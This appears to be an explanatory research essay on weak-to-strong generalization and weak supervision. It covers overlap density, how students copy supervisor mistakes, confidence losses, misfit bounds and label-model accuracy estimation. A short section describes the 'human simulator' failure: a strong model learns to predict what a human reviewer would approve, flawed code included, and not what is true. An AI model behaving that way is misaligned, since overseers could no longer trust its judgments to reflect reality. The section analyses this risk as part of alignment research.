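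Shin's post for Snorkel AI illustrates the idea with a photo of a car. A child recognizes the car by its wheels. An adult can also go by its body, headlights and windshield, and would recognize it even without the wheels. Suppose the adult has to learn what "car" means from photos that the child labeled. Photos of complete cars are the useful ones, because the child labels them correctly and the adult can connect the label with the body. A photo of only a wheel teaches nothing about car bodies, and the child's label for a car without wheels is unreliable.

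Overlap density is Shin and colleagues' term for the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. In the film reviews, "horrible" is an easy pattern and "never gets going" is a hard one.

The number of overlapping examples matters, as some invented figures show. Suppose 300 reviews contain only the hard phrase, and the supervisor's labels on them are no better than guesses. Another 400 contain both patterns, and the supervisor labels 95% of those correctly. Each label scores +1 if it links the phrase to the correct answer and −1 if it links it to the wrong one. The overlapping reviews add 380 − 20 = 360. The guesses add about 0, with a standard deviation of √300, or about 17, so the student can easily learn the phrase. Ten overlapping reviews would add only about 9, which chance variation in the guesses could outweigh.

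The formal version takes its framework from Lang and colleagues, including neighborhoods, robustness and expansion. Let $H$ be the examples with only the hard pattern and $O$ those with both. Let $\varepsilon_2$ be the supervisor's error rate on $H$, and let $\varepsilon_1$ be its lower error rate on examples with the easy pattern. The theorem assumes that the correctly labeled examples in $O$ expand to the wrongly labeled ones in $H$ with constant $c$. It also requires the student to fit the labels on $O$ and be robust there, failing on at most a share $1 - q - \varepsilon_1$ of those examples. The student's error on the hard-only examples of class $i$ then satisfies

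$$\mathrm{err}(f,y \mid S_i \cap H) \le \mathrm{err}(f,\tilde{y} \mid S_i \cap H) + \varepsilon_2 - 2c\,\varepsilon_2\, g$$

$$g = 1 - \mathrm{err}(f,\tilde{y} \mid S_i^{good} \cap O) - P\big(\overline{R_\eta(f)} \mid S_i^{good} \cap O\big)$$

Here $g$ is a lower bound on the share of correctly labeled overlapping examples on which the student is both correct and robust. By expansion, the student then corrects at least a share $cg$ of the supervisor's mistakes in $H$. The bound follows from the same accounting identity used in Lang and colleagues' theorem on pseudolabel correction, and Shin and colleagues say the result "largely follows" from that framework.

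For example, suppose the supervisor mislabels 40% of a class's hard-only examples, the student disagrees with it on 32% of them, and $g$ is 0.95. With $c = 0.8$, the bound on the student's error is 0.32 + 0.40 − 0.608 ≈ 0.11, far below the supervisor's 0.40. With $c = 0.3$, the bound is about 0.49, which is too high to guarantee any improvement.

This bound doesn't depend on the overlap density, because all its terms are shares within $H$ or within $O$. It would be the same whether one example in a thousand overlapped or half did. The theorem therefore supports the claim that hard-only examples must have neighbors among the overlapping ones, but not the claim that more overlap is better. That claim rests on the informal argument about how many examples the student needs to learn the hard pattern.

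Shin and colleagues also adapt the theorem on coverage expansion to a supervisor that abstains on hard-only examples, which is closer to how keyword rules behave. If the student is robust, its error on those examples is at most the larger of $q$ and $d/(c(1-\varepsilon_1))$, where $d$ is the rate at which it disagrees with the supervisor on $O$. With $d = 0.05$, $\varepsilon_1 = 0.05$ and $c = 0.5$, the second quantity is about 0.11.

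### Overlap in language models and in rule-trained models

Real datasets don't come with labels for easy and hard patterns, so Shin and colleagues estimate them with an algorithm:

1. Sort the examples by the supervisor's confidence and look for the point where the confidence scores shift. Treat the examples below it as hard-only.
2. For each remaining example, measure how similar its representation is to that of the closest hard-only example.
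3. Look for a shift in these similarity scores, and treat the examples above it as overlapping and the rest as easy-only.

They then built training sets in which the share of detected overlap ranged from 0% to 100%, and trained a student on each. For language models, they used 19 datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and a linear classifier on the features of Llama 3 8B as the student. For programmatic weak supervision, they used nine WRENCH datasets, with the Snorkel label model as the supervisor and a four-layer neural network as the student. This is the most direct comparison of the two settings so far, because it uses the same measurement and manipulation in both.

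Student accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap in both settings. Shin and colleagues describe three regimes:

- With little overlap, or very unreliable detection of it, the student does worse than its supervisor.
- With a moderate amount, it matches the supervisor or does slightly better.
- With a lot of overlap and reliable detection, it approaches the strong ceiling.

Examples of each regime appear in both settings. The full results in the appendix are less uniform, and for WRENCH the paper reports only that the student overtakes the label model in "many tasks". When the student on WRENCH was XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the trend was noisier but still visible. XGBoost also improved when a neural network had picked out the overlapping examples, which suggests that overlap depends partly on the data and not only on the model that detects it.

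XGBoost isn't pretrained, so its gains are some evidence that a rule-trained student can improve without pretraining. This evidence isn't conclusive for text, because another step must first turn the text into numbers, and if a pretrained network does this, the student still benefits from pretraining.

Shin and colleagues also ran a synthetic test in which they knew which examples overlapped. Each input had 20 easy and 20 hard features, and the supervisor received zeros in place of the hard ones. Both models were logistic regressions, so the student's only advantage was access to the hard features. The student trained only on overlapping examples, and most of its improvement over the supervisor came on hard-only test examples, where the supervisor could only guess. Adding easy-only or hard-only training examples instead produced no such gain.

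Consistent with this last result, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that models trained only on easy examples generalize poorly to hard ones, that they do worse as the difference in difficulty grows, and that this holds across model families and sizes. We would expect this if easy examples mostly lack the hard patterns, although a difficult question isn't the same as a question with a hard pattern.

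The real datasets provide weaker evidence than the synthetic test, mainly because their results depend on the detection algorithm. The table shows the algorithm's average output over 20 runs for six of the datasets. Its last column gives the number of training examples at every share of overlap.

| Dataset | Weakly labeled examples | Easy-only | Hard-only | Overlap | Examples per training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
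| Amazon reviews (language models) | 5,000 | 15% | 8% | 77% | 1,150 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF (language models) | 5,000 | 6% | 55% | 40% | 1,976 |
| PAWS, paraphrases (language models) | 5,000 | 36% | 51% | 13% | 663 |
| IMDb (WRENCH) | 10,000 | 6% | 49% | 45% | 2,469 |
| CDR (WRENCH) | 4,215 | 5% | 69% | 26% | 1,108 |
| Tennis (WRENCH) | 3,480 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 754 |

The estimated number of overlapping IMDb reviews averages 4,485 across runs, with a standard deviation of 2,621, so detection can't be very accurate in every run. Synthetic tests show that detection errors matter, especially when hard-only examples are mistaken for overlapping ones. Mistaking easy-only examples for overlapping ones does little harm until about 30% of the selected examples are wrong, at which point the student relies too heavily on the easy features.

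A higher share of overlap can also mean less training data. On PAWS, the algorithm found only 663 overlapping examples, so a training set of only these leaves out 87% of the data. Shin and colleagues kept the training set size constant within each dataset, which makes the comparison fair but limits every training set to the size of the smaller group. A student trained on every pseudolabel may do better than one trained on the ideal mixture.

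Label quality is a more serious confound. The algorithm classifies an example as hard-only if the supervisor is unsure about it, and the supervisor probably mislabels many of these. Raising the share of overlapping examples removes them, which also makes the student's labels cleaner. Some of the improvement would then come from ordinary filtering by confidence. Comparing overlapping examples with an equal number of easy-only ones would separate the two explanations, because the supervisor is confident about both. The synthetic test includes a version of this comparison, but the main experiments on real data mix easy-only and hard-only examples in the comparison group.

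The three regimes are also hard to prove wrong. When more overlap fails to help, one can always assign the dataset to the low regime by arguing that detection was too noisy, and nobody has measured detection noise on real data.

Shin and colleagues propose a practical use that would provide a better test. Given several sources of unlabeled data, their method repeatedly samples from whichever source seems to have the most overlap, with a bonus for sources it has rarely tried. They split each language dataset into one source with 90% detected overlap and one with 10%. The method beat random sampling on Amazon reviews and on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, but they don't expect it to help on every dataset. Sources that differ naturally would be a harder test than two that the same algorithm had separated.

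### Learning a task and eliciting one

In the overlap account, the pseudolabels teach the student connections it had no reason to make, such as between "never gets going" and a bad review. A pretrained language model has probably already learned that connection from other text, so the labels only need to indicate that the task is about sentiment. Burns and colleagues call this process eliciting, and they hope it will happen with superhuman models.

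If pretraining has already linked the easy and hard patterns, the student needs fewer overlapping examples in its training data. Overlap should then matter more for the four-layer network on WRENCH than for Llama 3 8B. Shin and colleagues test both kinds of student but don't compare how strongly each depends on overlap.

The number of labels a model needs helps show whether it is learning a task or using what it already knows. For seven of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues described the task to each model in a prompt, either alone or with five correctly labeled examples, without further training. Most model sizes did poorly, but for the largest models, prompting with five examples was competitive with fine-tuning on correct labels on many tasks. Five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits of information, far too little to teach science or ethics, so these models must have already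 known most of what they needed.

Prompting with weak labels gave lower accuracy than prompting with correct ones, but for the largest students it still matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally beat both.

Weak labels can also keep a model from using what it already knows. The pretraining data for the chess experiments included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the larger models could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. Students with much weaker supervisors sometimes solved fewer puzzles than the same model had solved before fine-tuning. PGR doesn't show this drop because it compares the student with its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the student solves 50% before fine-tuning and 45% after it, and the ceiling is 60%. PGR is 25/40, or about 0.63, although the weak labels made the student worse. The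 student's accuracy before fine-tuning should be a standard fourth measurement.

That measurement is less useful for a typical rule-trained model. An end model like BERT usually gets a new output layer with random weights, so its accuracy before training is near chance, regardless of what its pretrained layers represent about the subject. Varying the number of pseudolabels would be more informative. If a few dozen give almost the same accuracy as several thousand, training is mostly selecting something the model already represents.

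In another experiment by Burns and colleagues, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the large model's internal representations averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels first and then trained the linear classifier with correct labels, accuracy reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's representations. The result falls between learning and eliciting, because some of the knowledge was evidently there already but the weak labels did more than elicit it. The last step needed correct labels, so the experiment shows what the model represents after weak training but doesn't yet offer a way to extract it with a weak supervisor.

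### Pretraining leakage

If the gain comes mostly from eliciting what the student already knows, it matters where that knowledge came from. The student may already have seen human-level answers, a problem Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. They think questions like those in SciQ, a set of simple science questions, are highly likely to have appeared in some form in the pretraining data. Reward modeling has a similar problem when the student first trains on the text of the conversations, because people or stronger models may have written some of the responses.

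A superhuman model might acquire its most important abilities through reinforcement learning or by finding regularities in data that no person has described. These abilities may be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles something in the pretraining text, but they haven't tested this.

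The checkpoint experiment can't separate these effects. A later Pythia checkpoint has better general representations of language, but it has also been trained on more text in which people explain what is helpful or harmful. Either could produce the rise in accuracy that Yao and colleagues observed.

The AlexNet experiment is still the best evidence that leakage isn't the whole explanation, because its students had learned from images without category labels. But images of the same kind of object tend to look alike, and a good image model may group them together without labels. A model may not group programs in the same way by whether they contain a flaw that no person can find.

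Leakage is harmless or even welcome to people who use labeling functions in practice, because they want an accurate classifier for a task that people can do, whether its knowledge came from the pseudolabels or from pretraining. Leakage becomes a problem only when someone uses the results to predict how superhuman models will respond to human labels.

Programmatic weak supervision can avoid leakage by using students without pretraining, such as a small network or XGBoost on tables of numbers. But those students have to learn the task from the labels, whereas the hope for superhuman models is that weak labels can elicit abilities they already have. A suitable student would have strong abilities that it didn't get from people. One example is a chess network trained only by playing against itself, which could have learned things about the game that no human player has written down. People or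 simple rules could label positions for it, and a stronger chess engine could supply the answers needed to measure the gain.

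## Which mistakes the student copies

Even a strong student is no more accurate than its supervisor on the labeled examples if it matches every label. Pretraining and better features help only if the student fails to fit some of the wrong labels, which depends on how easily the student can express the supervisor's mistakes.

### A rule that one student copies and another doesn't

In the IMDb experiment, Lang and colleagues also trained a bag-of-words classifier, a student that ignores word order and adds up one weight for each word in the review. Weights of +1 on "incredible", −1 on "horrible" and 0 on all other words reproduce the rule exactly. The table gives accuracy on the test reviews.

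| Test reviews | Rule | Bag-of-words student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, negative (4% of all) | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Covered, positive (2%) | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Uncovered, negative (46%) | no label | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Uncovered, positive (48%) | no label | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| All reviews | not applicable | 50.1 | 81.8 |
| All reviews, after training on gold labels | not applicable | 84.9 | 89.4 |

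The bag-of-words student matches the rule's accuracy to the decimal on both covered groups, so it apparently copied every mistake. It labeled every uncovered review negative, which is right about half the time. The same classifier reaches 84.9% when trained on gold labels, so it can represent sentiment fairly well. It trails SentenceBERT by less than 5 points when both are trained on gold labels, but by almost 32 when both are trained on the rule's labels.

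A SentenceBERT embedding doesn't cleanly record whether a particular word occurs in a review, so a linear classifier on top of it can't fit the rule exactly and learns something closer to sentiment instead. The rule's mistakes are simple to state, but only a student with direct access to the words can easily copy them. Lang and colleagues note that a penalty on large weights could keep even the bag-of-words student from relying on two words alone.

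### Counting copied mistakes

On a yes-or-no task, as in the calculation behind Theorem 4.1, a student's gain over its supervisor is the number of the supervisor's mistakes it corrects minus the number of the supervisor's right answers it gets wrong. Its disagreement with the supervisor is the sum of those two numbers.

Suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the student corrects 120 of the 300 mistakes but gets 35 of the supervisor's right answers wrong. The student is right on 785 questions and agrees with the supervisor on 845. A student that always gave the true answer would agree on 700. A student that agrees on more than 700 must therefore have copied some of the supervisor's mistakes, and this one copied 180.

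Burns and colleagues found this pattern with plain fine-tuning on the language tasks, chess and reward modeling, at all model sizes. Student-supervisor agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy.

Larger students copied less, even though they have more capacity to fit the labels and were trained to do so. The decline was steepest on examples the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Earlier research on distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, also found that students fail to match their teachers even when they have the capacity to do so.

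A student that copies its supervisor less doesn't always recover more of the performance gap. In chess, both agreement with the supervisor and PGR fell as the student grew. A chess position has many possible moves, so a student can replace the supervisor's wrong move with a different wrong move, which lowers agreement without improving accuracy. The strong ceiling also rises with the student's size, so a larger student has a wider gap to recover.

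How much a student copies also changes during training. For reward models with a large gap between student and supervisor, accuracy on the true labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. With small gaps, it usually kept rising. The students whose accuracy fell were learning the supervisor's pattern of mistakes, which carries over to new examples. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it sees repeatedly, because these students had seen each example at most once.

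A held-out set of weak labels is a poor guide to when training should stop, because it contains the same kind of mistakes as the training labels. On the language tasks, choosing the stopping point with gold labels instead of weak ones would have raised PGR by about 10 points. Some of the students' success in these experiments may therefore come from ending training before they had learned all the mistakes.

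### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

An appendix to the weak-to-strong paper varies the mistakes while keeping the supervisor's accuracy fixed. In its simplest experiment, Burns and colleagues took a mid-sized model's internal representation of SciQ science questions and trained linear classifiers on it. Each supervisor used only the first $k$ numbers in the representation and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. They compared three kinds of weak label:

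- The supervisor's own predictions, which the student can copy perfectly. The student barely improved on the supervisor, and its agreement was well above the supervisor's accuracy.
- Correct labels with random flips, at the same accuracy as the supervisor. The mistakes are unpredictable, and the student did substantially better than its labels.
- Predictions of a supervisor that used 300 numbers, with random flips added. The student ended up close to the accuracy of that supervisor without the flips.

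In the last case the student removed the noise and kept the bias. A student trained on many human ratings would probably do the same, and its answers would approach what the raters believe when they are alert.

A second experiment, on the language tasks, started from correct labels and flipped as many as a given weak model would get wrong. It varied how those labels were chosen, for example at random or by taking the longest questions. Results varied widely even though the label sets were equally accurate. When the mistakes came from a real weak model, the student often improved at first and then overfitted. When they fell on the longest questions, it overfitted much faster. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Mistakes that depend on a question's length resemble mistakes that depend on a keyword, since both follow from a single visible property of the input.

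The last experiment changes only how easy the mistakes are to copy. Burns and colleagues kept the same weak labels but added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's answer and asked what the model thought. The student could then match the labels perfectly by repeating that answer. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, their most successful method on the language tasks, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. The uncertainty on the 0.046 was 0.108, so the average could easily be zero, although a few tasks still showed a clear gain.

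This is the most direct evidence that the gains in the main experiments depend on the supervisor being hard for the student to copy. The labels and the student's knowledge of the subject stayed the same. The experiment is extreme, though, because a real supervisor's answer isn't printed next to the question.

### Reinforcing the student's own answers

Burns and colleagues designed the confidence loss to let the student keep an answer that contradicts its label. For a yes-or-no task, let $f(x)$ be the student's probability of "yes" and $f_w(x)$ the weak supervisor's. The loss is

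$$L(f) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, which measures how far a prediction is from its target, and $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold $t$. Over the first fifth of training, the weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. Using this formula is equivalent to training on one blended target, $(1-\alpha)f_w(x) + \alpha\hat{f}_t(x)$.

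Suppose the weak label is 80% "yes", the student predicts 10%, the threshold is 50% and $\alpha$ is 0.75. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student toward 80%. The blended target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.20, so the student moves slightly toward the label and still predicts "no". If the student had started at 40%, the target would also be 20%, and the student would become more confident in "no". When $\alpha$ is at least one half, a single weak label can't change the student's answer, although labels on other examples still can.

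The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early in training, when they indicate what the task is. After that, the student learns largely from its own answers, which works well if it has already learned the true task but would reinforce the weak labels' mistakes if it had learned to copy them.

On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised PGR by a large amount. The student also agreed with the supervisor less, mostly on examples where the supervisor was wrong, and overfitted much less. In a few settings, the student's accuracy was higher than its agreement with the supervisor's labels. On a yes-or-no task, this happens only when the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

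The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and its threshold requires an estimate of how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes", since their datasets are balanced. They consider this practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

Most of their other attempts to prevent copying failed. Stronger weight penalties didn't help, nor did updating only a small part of the network. Adding random noise to the weak labels obscures the supervisor's correct answers as well as its mistakes. It made the student copy the labels less well, especially early in training, but didn't improve the student's accuracy.

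Another failure bears on the theory of neighborhoods and expansion. Lang and colleagues suggest training the student to fit the weak labels while staying as robust as possible among neighbors. Burns and colleagues had already tried a similar method, using the student to rephrase each input and penalizing it for answering the two versions differently. They found no improvement on a selection of language datasets. We would expect this if a small model misjudges most paraphrases of a question it gets wrong, because consistency would then spread wrong answers as readily as right ones. They didn't tune the method fully, so the result is only weak evidence against paraphrases as the relevant neighborhood for a small model's mistakes.

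### Two theories of what survives fine-tuning

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur published a theory in 2024 that measures the student's gain by its disagreement with the supervisor, or misfit. It applies to predictions that are numbers and to errors measured by squared distance. The student must come from a convex set of functions, a condition that Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, also note in their summary of the result. Convex means that the average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. If the true function $y$ belongs to the set, and the student $f$ is the member that best fits the supervisor $\tilde{y}$, then

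$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{y}-y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(f-\tilde{y})^2\big]$$

The set is convex, so a small step from $f$ straight toward the truth stays inside it. That step can't bring the student closer to the supervisor, because $f$ is already the closest member. The directions from $f$ to the truth and to the supervisor are therefore at least 90 degrees apart, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

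If the supervisor's squared error is 0.20 and the student's misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. If the student copies the supervisor perfectly, the misfit is 0 and the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. Measuring the misfit doesn't require gold labels, so the result may offer a way to estimate gains on tasks whose answers nobody can check.

However, its conditions are hard to verify on such tasks. The set is convex when only a linear layer on fixed features is trained, but generally not when all of a network's weights change. The set must also contain the truth, which nobody can confirm on a task nobody can check. Disagreement alone proves little on classification tasks. In the IMDb experiment, SentenceBERT disagreed with the rule more often on covered positive reviews than on covered negative ones, yet the clear gain was on the negative reviews.

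Somerstep and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result. They model a strong language model as a mixture of "concepts", such as the different personas it can adopt, and alignment as selecting one of them. The weak supervisor uses the right concept but gives flawed answers. In their example, GPT-3.5 is trained to talk like a pirate on answers from a smaller model, Falcon 7B. One of those answers is in fluent pirate but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*.

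They represent fine-tuning as linear regression on the weak labels, with a penalty of strength $\eta$ for moving away from the student's original behavior. If $\epsilon_w^2$ is the supervisor's squared bias and $\epsilon_s^2$ is that of the strong model before training, the student's expected squared error is at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2\epsilon_w^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2\epsilon_s^2$$

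plus a further term that is never negative. With biases of 0.20 and 0.60, the best choice of $\eta$ is 1/3, and the error is still at least 0.15. More labels don't lower this limit. When the supervisor's errors are random, they average out and the student has no lasting bias, as in the experiments with random flips.

The bound allows improvement, since 0.15 is less than the supervisor's 0.20. It is also consistent with the misfit theory. Student and supervisor are both linear functions of the same inputs here, so without the penalty the student can fit the supervisor exactly. Its misfit is then zero, and both theories predict no gain. Which theory better describes a real language model depends mostly on whether that model can express its supervisor's mistakes.

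### Using the labels only as a hint

Somerstep and colleagues propose label refinement, in which the strong model rewrites the weak labels before it is trained on them. The strong model sees several weakly labeled examples in its prompt, infers from them what kind of answer to give, and answers the question itself. In the pirate example, GPT-3.5 kept the style and named Paul Newman.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows that refinement also leaves an error that more data can't remove. The strong model has to guess the intended concept from the examples, and it normally gives some weight to wrong concepts. For example, if it is 90% sure that the user wants a pirate persona, about one in ten refined answers will come from another persona. The guess gets worse if the supervisor's flaws make its answers resemble a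 different concept.

They also describe an idealized procedure whose error does shrink to zero. It estimates the concepts in the strong model's own answers and in the weak labels, matches the two sets, and uses the weak labels only to choose a concept. In a small test, they sorted GPT-4o-mini's answers into clusters and fine-tuned it on the cluster closest to the weak labels. Plain fine-tuning on the weak labels reduced accuracy. Refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona incompletely, while the clustering method preserved accuracy and transferred the persona.

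The test assumed that the base model already mixed a wanted and an unwanted persona, and the 2025 paper warns that the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The persona task is also unusually favorable because the supervisor's mistakes concern facts and its instruction concerns style, so the strong model can follow the instruction without copying the mistakes. This separation is lost when the label is itself a judgment of whether an answer is right, because a wrong label is then also a wrong instruction.

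### Predicting the supervisor instead of the answer

In the earlier example, a reviewer approves 40 flawed code changes by mistake. A student that learns to predict what the reviewer would say will match every label, while one that learns whether code is sound will contradict those 40. The training objective therefore favors predicting the reviewer. A method that selects the concept closest to the labels would also choose the reviewer's opinion.

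Researchers who study how to extract knowledge from models call this failure the human simulator. Burns and colleagues worry that it will be a bigger problem with superhuman models than in their experiments, a concern they call imitation saliency. A concept is salient to a model if the model already represents it well enough to learn it easily, and human judgments will probably be more salient to a superhuman model than a GPT-2-level model's judgments were to GPT-4.

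The finding that larger students copy less could therefore reverse when the supervisors are people. A larger model may be worse at fitting a small model's odd mistakes and better at predicting a person's typical ones. Burns and colleagues haven't measured this, but they suggest having third-grade children label data for the strongest models, to check whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors.

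| Source of mistakes | What the mistakes depend on | How easy they are to copy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | One or two words | Trivial for a student that counts words, hard for a classifier on sentence embeddings | One experiment on film reviews |
| Small language model | Many features of the text | Harder for larger students, though all copy some | Experiments on language tasks, chess and reward modeling |
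| People, through tiredness or carelessness | Little that the student can see | Hard, and they average out | By analogy with random flips |
| People, through shared limits of judgment | What people find convincing or overlook | Probably easy for a model that predicts people well | Argument only |

Keyword rules may be a better stand-in for people than small models are in how easily a student can copy their mistakes, provided that the student can read the keywords. BERT can, because it receives the text word by word and training usually changes all of its weights. In WRENCH, BERT scored within a point of the combined rules on TREC and SemEval. It could have copied the rules, or it could have corrected many of their mistakes and made as many new ones. Counting how often BERT agrees with the rules on the examples they got wrong would show which happened. The datasets and rules are public, so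 the test would need no new labels.

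## Several supervisors with independent errors

Without gold labels, a single supervisor's mistakes can't be distinguished from its correct answers. But programmatic weak supervision nearly always uses several rules, and when two of them disagree, at least one must be wrong. Label models use these disagreements to estimate each rule's accuracy. The main weak-to-strong experiments have only one supervisor, so they have no equivalent step. If models trained on rule-generated labels improve because of this step, their gains are poor evidence about training with a single weak supervisor.

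### Estimating accuracy from agreement

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that can be worked out by hand for three rules. Each label is +1 or −1, so the product of a rule's label $\lambda$ and the true label $y$ is +1 when the rule is right and −1 when it is wrong. If the average of this product is $a$, the rule's accuracy is $(1+a)/2$. A rule that guesses at random has $a = 0$, and one that is right 80% of the time has $a = 0.6$.

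Nobody can compute $a$ directly, because the true labels are unknown. But multiplying two rules' labels together makes the true label cancel, since $y^2 = 1$:

$$\lambda_1\lambda_2 = (\lambda_1 y)(\lambda_2 y)$$

If the two rules make their mistakes independently, the average of this product is $a_1a_2$. That average is easy to measure, because it depends only on how often the rules agree. A third rule gives two more products, and three equations are enough for three unknowns:

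$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\;\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_2\lambda_3]}}$$

Three rules that never abstain and are right 80%, 70% and 90% of the time have $a$ values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. If their mistakes are independent, Rules 1 and 2 agree on 62% of reviews, so the average product of their votes is 0.24. The average product is 0.48 for Rules 1 and 3 and 0.32 for Rules 2 and 3. Then $a_1 = \sqrt{0.24 \times 0.48 / 0.32} = 0.6$, which is 80% accuracy, and the same formula recovers the other two accuracies exactly.

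Now suppose Rules 1 and 2 check for similar words and tend to fail on the same reviews. Each is as accurate as before, but they are now wrong together on 13.5% of reviews instead of 6%. They agree on 77% of reviews, and their average product rises to 0.54. Rule 3's mistakes are still independent of theirs.

| | Independent mistakes | Rules 1 and 2 share mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Average product, Rules 1 and 2 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
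| Average product, Rules 1 and 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average product, Rules 2 and 3 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Estimate for Rule 1 (truly 80%) | 80% | 95% |
| Estimate for Rule 2 (truly 70%) | 70% | 80% |
| Estimate for Rule 3 (truly 90%) | 90% | 77% |

The formula counts the extra agreement as accuracy, so the best rule comes out last.

The bad estimates then make the combined labels less accurate. If mistakes are independent, the best way to combine rules is a weighted vote, as *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) derives for a system that ranks search results. Each rule's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. With the estimates in the last column, the weights are 2.94, 1.39 and 1.19. Rule 1 has more weight than the other two together, so the combined label is always Rule 1's label and is right 80% of the time. A plain majority vote would be right 84% of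 the time, and Rule 3 alone 90%.

The label model is also badly overconfident. When Rules 1 and 2 agree and Rule 3 dissents, which happens on 18.5% of reviews, it gives the pair's label a 96% chance of being right, but the true figure is 34%. Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025) warn about this kind of failure in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, because practitioners often keep only the high-confidence labels for training. They propose computing an interval for the true probability instead. The interval covers every distribution of labels consistent with the rules' observed behavior and rough bounds on their error rates, and doesn't require a model of how the rules depend on each other.

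### What the estimate assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the rules are independent given the true label. Rules can agree because they are both right, but once we know the true label, one rule's mistake must not make another's more likely. Álvarez and colleagues say the dependences between rules are largely unknown in practice, and give classifiers trained on overlapping data as an example.

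Dependence does less harm if the user knows which rules depend on each other. Fu and colleagues let the user supply a graph of these dependencies, and use only triplets whose members are independent. In the example, this requires a fourth rule. If Rule 4 is independent of the others and right 75% of the time, Rules 1, 3 and 4 form a valid triplet, and $\sqrt{0.48 \times 0.30 / 0.40}$ gives the correct 0.6 for Rule 1. Rules 2, 3 and 4 likewise give the correct value for Rule 2.

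A fourth rule can also reveal an unsuspected dependence. Four rules have six pairwise products but only four unknown accuracies, so the products constrain one another. If all four rules are independent, multiplying the product for Rules 1 and 2 by the product for Rules 3 and 4 gives the same result as the other two ways of pairing the rules. Here the first pairing gives 0.54 × 0.40 = 0.216 and the other two each give 0.096, so Rules 1 and 2 stand out. With only three rules, the equations have a solution whether or not the rules are independent, so they can't reveal the dependence.

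Agreement also can't distinguish good rules from equally bad ones. Rules that are right 20%, 30% and 10% of the time give the same products as the three above, because reversing every label leaves the agreements unchanged. Fu and colleagues therefore assume that the rules are better than chance on average. They also take the share of positive examples as given, although one can estimate it from the votes.

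Finally, the simple calculation assumes that a rule is equally accurate on both classes. The keyword rule in the IMDb experiment was far more accurate on negative reviews than on positive ones.

### Label models against majority vote

The estimates go wrong easily, so it matters how much an end model gains from them. Zhang and colleagues tested each label model on the same WRENCH datasets, both directly and as a source of training labels for an end model. The table shows averages that combine accuracy and F1 scores. Dawid–Skene is a 1979 method for estimating the error rates of human observers, and data programming is the method of Ratner, De Sa and colleagues. The two end-model columns are for soft labels.

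| Label model | Applied directly (14 datasets) | Small neural network trained on its labels (14 datasets) | BERT trained on its labels (10 text datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.91 | 70.17 | 72.79 |
| Dawid–Skene | 53.38 | 65.48 | 66.89 |
| Data programming | 55.51 | 63.26 | 67.18 |
| MeTaL | 58.40 | 68.98 | 70.26 |
| Triplet method | 45.00 | 57.74 | 51.12 |

MeTaL beats the majority vote by 1.5 points when the two are applied directly. When an end model is trained on each method's labels, the majority vote beats every other method, including when the end model is RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) tested weak supervision on a newer set of tasks and also found the majority vote among the best label models, along with Dawid–Skene.

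The triplet method's averages are low because it sometimes fails completely. On SMS spam, which has 73 handwritten rules, BERT scored an F1 of 7.32 when trained on its labels and 94.85 when trained on majority-vote labels. On Yelp, which has eight rules, the triplet method beat the majority vote, 88.86 to 85.64. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best.

Elaborate weights matter so little partly because rules often don't overlap. On IMDb, the average rule labels 23.6% of reviews, so five rules cast about 118 votes per 100 reviews. About 88 of those reviews get at least one vote, so at most 30 get two or more. Weights can change a label only where votes conflict, which happens in only some of the reviews with multiple votes.

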